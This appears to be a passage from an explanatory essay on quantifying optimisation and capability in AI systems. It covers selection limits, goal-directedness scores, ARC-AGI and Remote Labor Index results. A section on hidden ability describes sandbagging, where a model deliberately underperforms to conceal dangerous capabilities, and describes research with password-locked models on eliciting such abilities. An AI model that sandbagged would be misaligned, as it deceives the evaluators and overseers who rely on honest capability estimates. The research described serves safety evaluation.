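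When comparisons are plentiful, the limit on the gain depends only on $K$. Picking the best of 16 uses 1.84 nats, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve and the scorer is perfect, the actual gain is 1.77, fairly close to the limit. When comparisons are scarce, they set the limit instead. With 1,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the gain can't exceed about 3.7 standard deviations, and selecting harder than 6.9 nats (about the best of 2,700) doesn't raise that limit. A million comparisons would raise it only to 5.3.

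Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root pattern using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A selector with too few comparisons has too little information for extra attempts to help.

### Whether a system is pursuing a goal

In best-of-n sampling, we know what the selector is optimising for, but with an agent that acts by itself, we first have to ask whether it has a goal.

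MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure a system's goal-directedness by how much better we can predict its actions if we suppose that it has a certain goal. This quantifies what the airport passenger does when predicting where the friend will drive. Their example is a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each direction a probability of one half, so each move carries 1 bit of surprise. For an observer who supposes that the mouse wants the cheese but makes a mistake one time in five, the average surprise is only 0.72 bits. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.28 bits.

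For a single choice among $m$ actions, the general formula is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log_2\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log_2\frac1m\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour. The prediction $\pi_\beta$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility. This is the same exponential rule as in the railway example, with $\beta$ in place of the optimiser's power. Because we choose whichever $\beta$ predicts best, doubling every utility doesn't change the score. A system that can't affect its supposed goal always scores zero.

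A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the goal is equally useful for predicting both. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the second mouse a negative score. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse facing ten such choices could score up to 10 bits. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to calculate, based on whether behaviour looks nearly optimal for many goals that reward only a few states.

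These scores depend on ability as well as effort. If the mouse has a cold and goes the right way only 60% of the time, its score falls to 0.03 bits, though it may want the cheese as much as before.

### Whether a system uses the ability it has

To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

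$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best that a system with the same abilities could do.

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to average 17.5 cm but hurries and averages 17 cm, its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have achieved, or 2/2.5 = 0.8. A model that measures badly and could average only 16.5 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are shorter.

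Everitt and colleagues estimated ability by testing the parts of a task separately. They asked each model only to measure the height of one block, recorded its errors, and used 10,000 simulations to estimate how good its towers would be if it always measured that well. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building them while random actions and Wikipedia passages interfered. In spring 2025 they tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each version.

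Most of the models didn't use their abilities fully, even with so few blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor tower from the readings it had. Long conversations don't seem to be the main reason they fell short. Gemini models usually did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models managed the whole task themselves.

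Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a requested arrangement, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. It therefore got a lower goal-directedness score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

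The test measures effort towards the goal in the prompt, and models may have other aims. Companies often train them to give short answers, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Stopping early doesn't show that a model lacks goals, just as a person who stops measuring to go to lunch still has a goal. The score depends entirely on picking the right goal, unlike effective empowerment, which is measured without regard to what an agent is trying to do.

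Researchers sometimes treat persistence as a simpler sign of commitment. Everitt and colleagues checked whether models would rebuild a tower after it fell down, and mostly found the same ranking of models as before. But persistence can also hinder performance. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested whether people and models would continue with a goal or switch to a better offer. GPT-5 was more reluctant to switch than people were, and completed slightly fewer goals on average (36.7 against 38.6). Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each.

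In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through mazes. Its choices got worse as the mazes got bigger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. They also trained probes, small programs that read the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves mostly made sense given that map. This helps to distinguish poor steering from a mistaken map, because a model that heads for the wrong square may be wrong about where the goal is.

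Some of the mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It seems more likely that the model had learned that keys are usually worth having than that it was planning to gather resources, since the key did nothing for any goal in the maze.

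### Ability that a model doesn't show

Everitt and colleagues' test measures a model's ability by its results on the small tasks, so a model that did equally badly on the small tasks and the large one would appear to be using its full ability. Evaluators have to consider this possibility because a model might deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, which they call sandbagging. More often, a model does badly because the test doesn't suit it.

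The basic method is to test a model in its default state, then test it again with better prompts, more tools or further training, and see how much the score improves. The improvement is a minimum estimate of the hidden ability, since an untried method might bring out more.

A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. ARC Prize's recent report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of the model on unfamiliar games with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

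| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Every row and column shows results for the same model. From the standard results alone, a reader would have concluded that it needed a great deal of reasoning to do moderately well. With its reasoning preserved, it did very well with no extra effort. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, partly because the standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

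Companies also deliberately create gaps between what a system can do and what the public can get it to do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, filters send many biology and cybersecurity requests to less capable models. For several tests in these fields, the page therefore gives results for Mythos 5.2, a restricted version, or for models "without safeguards". The results a member of the public gets are thus a poor guide to what somebody could do with the filters removed.

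Researchers test which methods reveal a deliberately hidden ability by hiding one themselves. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. According to a summary of the paper on an online forum, further training worked best, showing the model a few solved examples or writing the start of its answer worked fairly well, and directly adjusting its internal activity was ineffective.

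*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports more success from targeting particular attention heads, the components inside the network that move information between words. It still describes training on correct examples as the most widely used method, and says that this method needs only a few examples.

Training makes the results harder to interpret, however, because it can also teach a model something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. Their solution is to count how much information the model has to absorb from the examples. If $\ell_i$ is the model's surprise, in bits, at the correct answer to example $i$ just before training on it, and $L$ is its average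 surprise at new examples once training is over, the excess description length is

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L).$$

Suppose two models both start by guessing at random on questions with four possible answers, so each correct answer carries 2 bits of surprise. The first model identifies the task from one example and gets all the rest right, for a total of 2 bits. The second model's surprise falls steadily from 2 bits to zero over 2,000 examples, for a total of about 2,000 bits. Both went from 25% to 100% accuracy, but the first evidently had the ability already, while the second had to learn it. If the answers were random, neither model could improve, and the total surprise above its final level would be about zero however many examples it saw.

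In the experiments in *Bits That Count*, bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to unlock a large part of what the model could eventually do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the size of the change to the network instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half the gap between a pretrained model's score and its score after further training of the whole network.

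By the same count, giving a trained builder a drawing is a smaller change than giving an untrained neighbour a year of carpentry lessons. But there is no sharp boundary between reminding and teaching. A carpenter who has built only barns might need a week of instruction to build a cottage, and which of the two we call that is partly a matter of taste.

AI companies also look for sandbagging more directly. In a report that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate concealment, but the Astra results show that a model can fall far short of its ability without concealing anything.

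### How quickly a system gains a skill

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can train a system in almost any skill with enough data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The ARC-AGI tests grew out of this idea, and ARC Prize, which runs them, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

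The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, and each puzzle in the second was solved by at least two members of the public. The third version replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions, all of which people can solve. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, players have to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and then plan their moves.

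ARC Prize's results page shows how quickly the scores have changed in 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
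| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The harness may account for some of the jump between July and September, but even in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6's listed score. The first version of the test no longer separates these models. GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small were both close to human level on it, though neither could do much in an unfamiliar game.

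The third version also counts actions, which makes it a closer match for Chollet's idea. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once the best models understood how a game worked, they generally finished it about as efficiently as people did. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually succeeded.

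Much of what Astra did in the games was preparation. It invented a compact notation for tracking objects and writing down plans. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote one program to find routes through a maze with guards, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Each program makes many later moves easier to find, though it doesn't make any moves itself.

Counting actions leaves out the money spent and the player's earlier experience. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while the human testers got roughly $13 per game plus a small bonus for finishing. People bring a lifetime of experience to a new game, and a language model brings its training, which may include a vast number of other games. If two systems need the same number of actions, Chollet's definition ranks the one with far less relevant training higher. Hidden test games prevent a model from memorising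 the answers, but they don't measure how much related practice it has had.

ARC Prize itself doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations in which people learn.

### Success rates and bits

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can do work that people have paid for. It includes 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, each with the client's instructions, any necessary files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the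 agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% on the index. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The index measures the ability an agent already has, as far as the agent shows it under test conditions. The rise over thirteen months is between successive models, so it reflects the research that went into them rather than anything an agent learned on the job.

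These percentages can't be converted directly into bits of optimisation, because they are the agents' own chances of success, and bits of optimisation depend on how likely success was by default. Treating them as default probabilities would give 5.3 bits to the agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time and only 1.3 bits to the one that succeeds 41.3% of the time, so the better agent would score lower.

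The index doesn't come with a default distribution, and we could choose very different ones. If the default is that nobody does any work, a finished set of architectural drawings has essentially no chance of appearing in an empty folder, and each success scores infinitely many bits. If the default is a second freelancer who matches the first one half the time, each success scores one bit. A cheap, clumsy program might fall somewhere in between. Counting failures as zero, the averages would be:

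| Default chance of success | Bits per success | Average at 2.5% | Average at 41.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 8.2 |

In the first row, both agents score above zero even though they do worse than the baseline. Averaging Yudkowsky's bits has already caused this problem elsewhere. The newer agent scores about 16 times as much as the older one in every row, but only because the example gives every project the same default chance. Real projects differ, so the baseline can affect the comparison. If most of the newer agent's extra successes were on easy projects, the ratio in bits would be smaller.

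Mazeika and colleagues offer two other scales that avoid some of these difficulties. One is the total price of the projects an agent completes, up to a maximum of $143,991. It uses money as a utility function, so a $10,000 project counts fifty times as much as a $200 one, regardless of how hard each was for the agent. The other is an Elo score, as in chess, with human professionals set at 1,000 points and a difference of 400 points representing odds of ten to one. On that scale, an automation rate of 2.5% corresponds to about 364 points and 41.3% to about 939. Elo scores are logarithmic, like bits, and have a reference point, but they measure how an agent's work compares with a professional's rather than how unlikely that work would have been if nobody had tried to do it.
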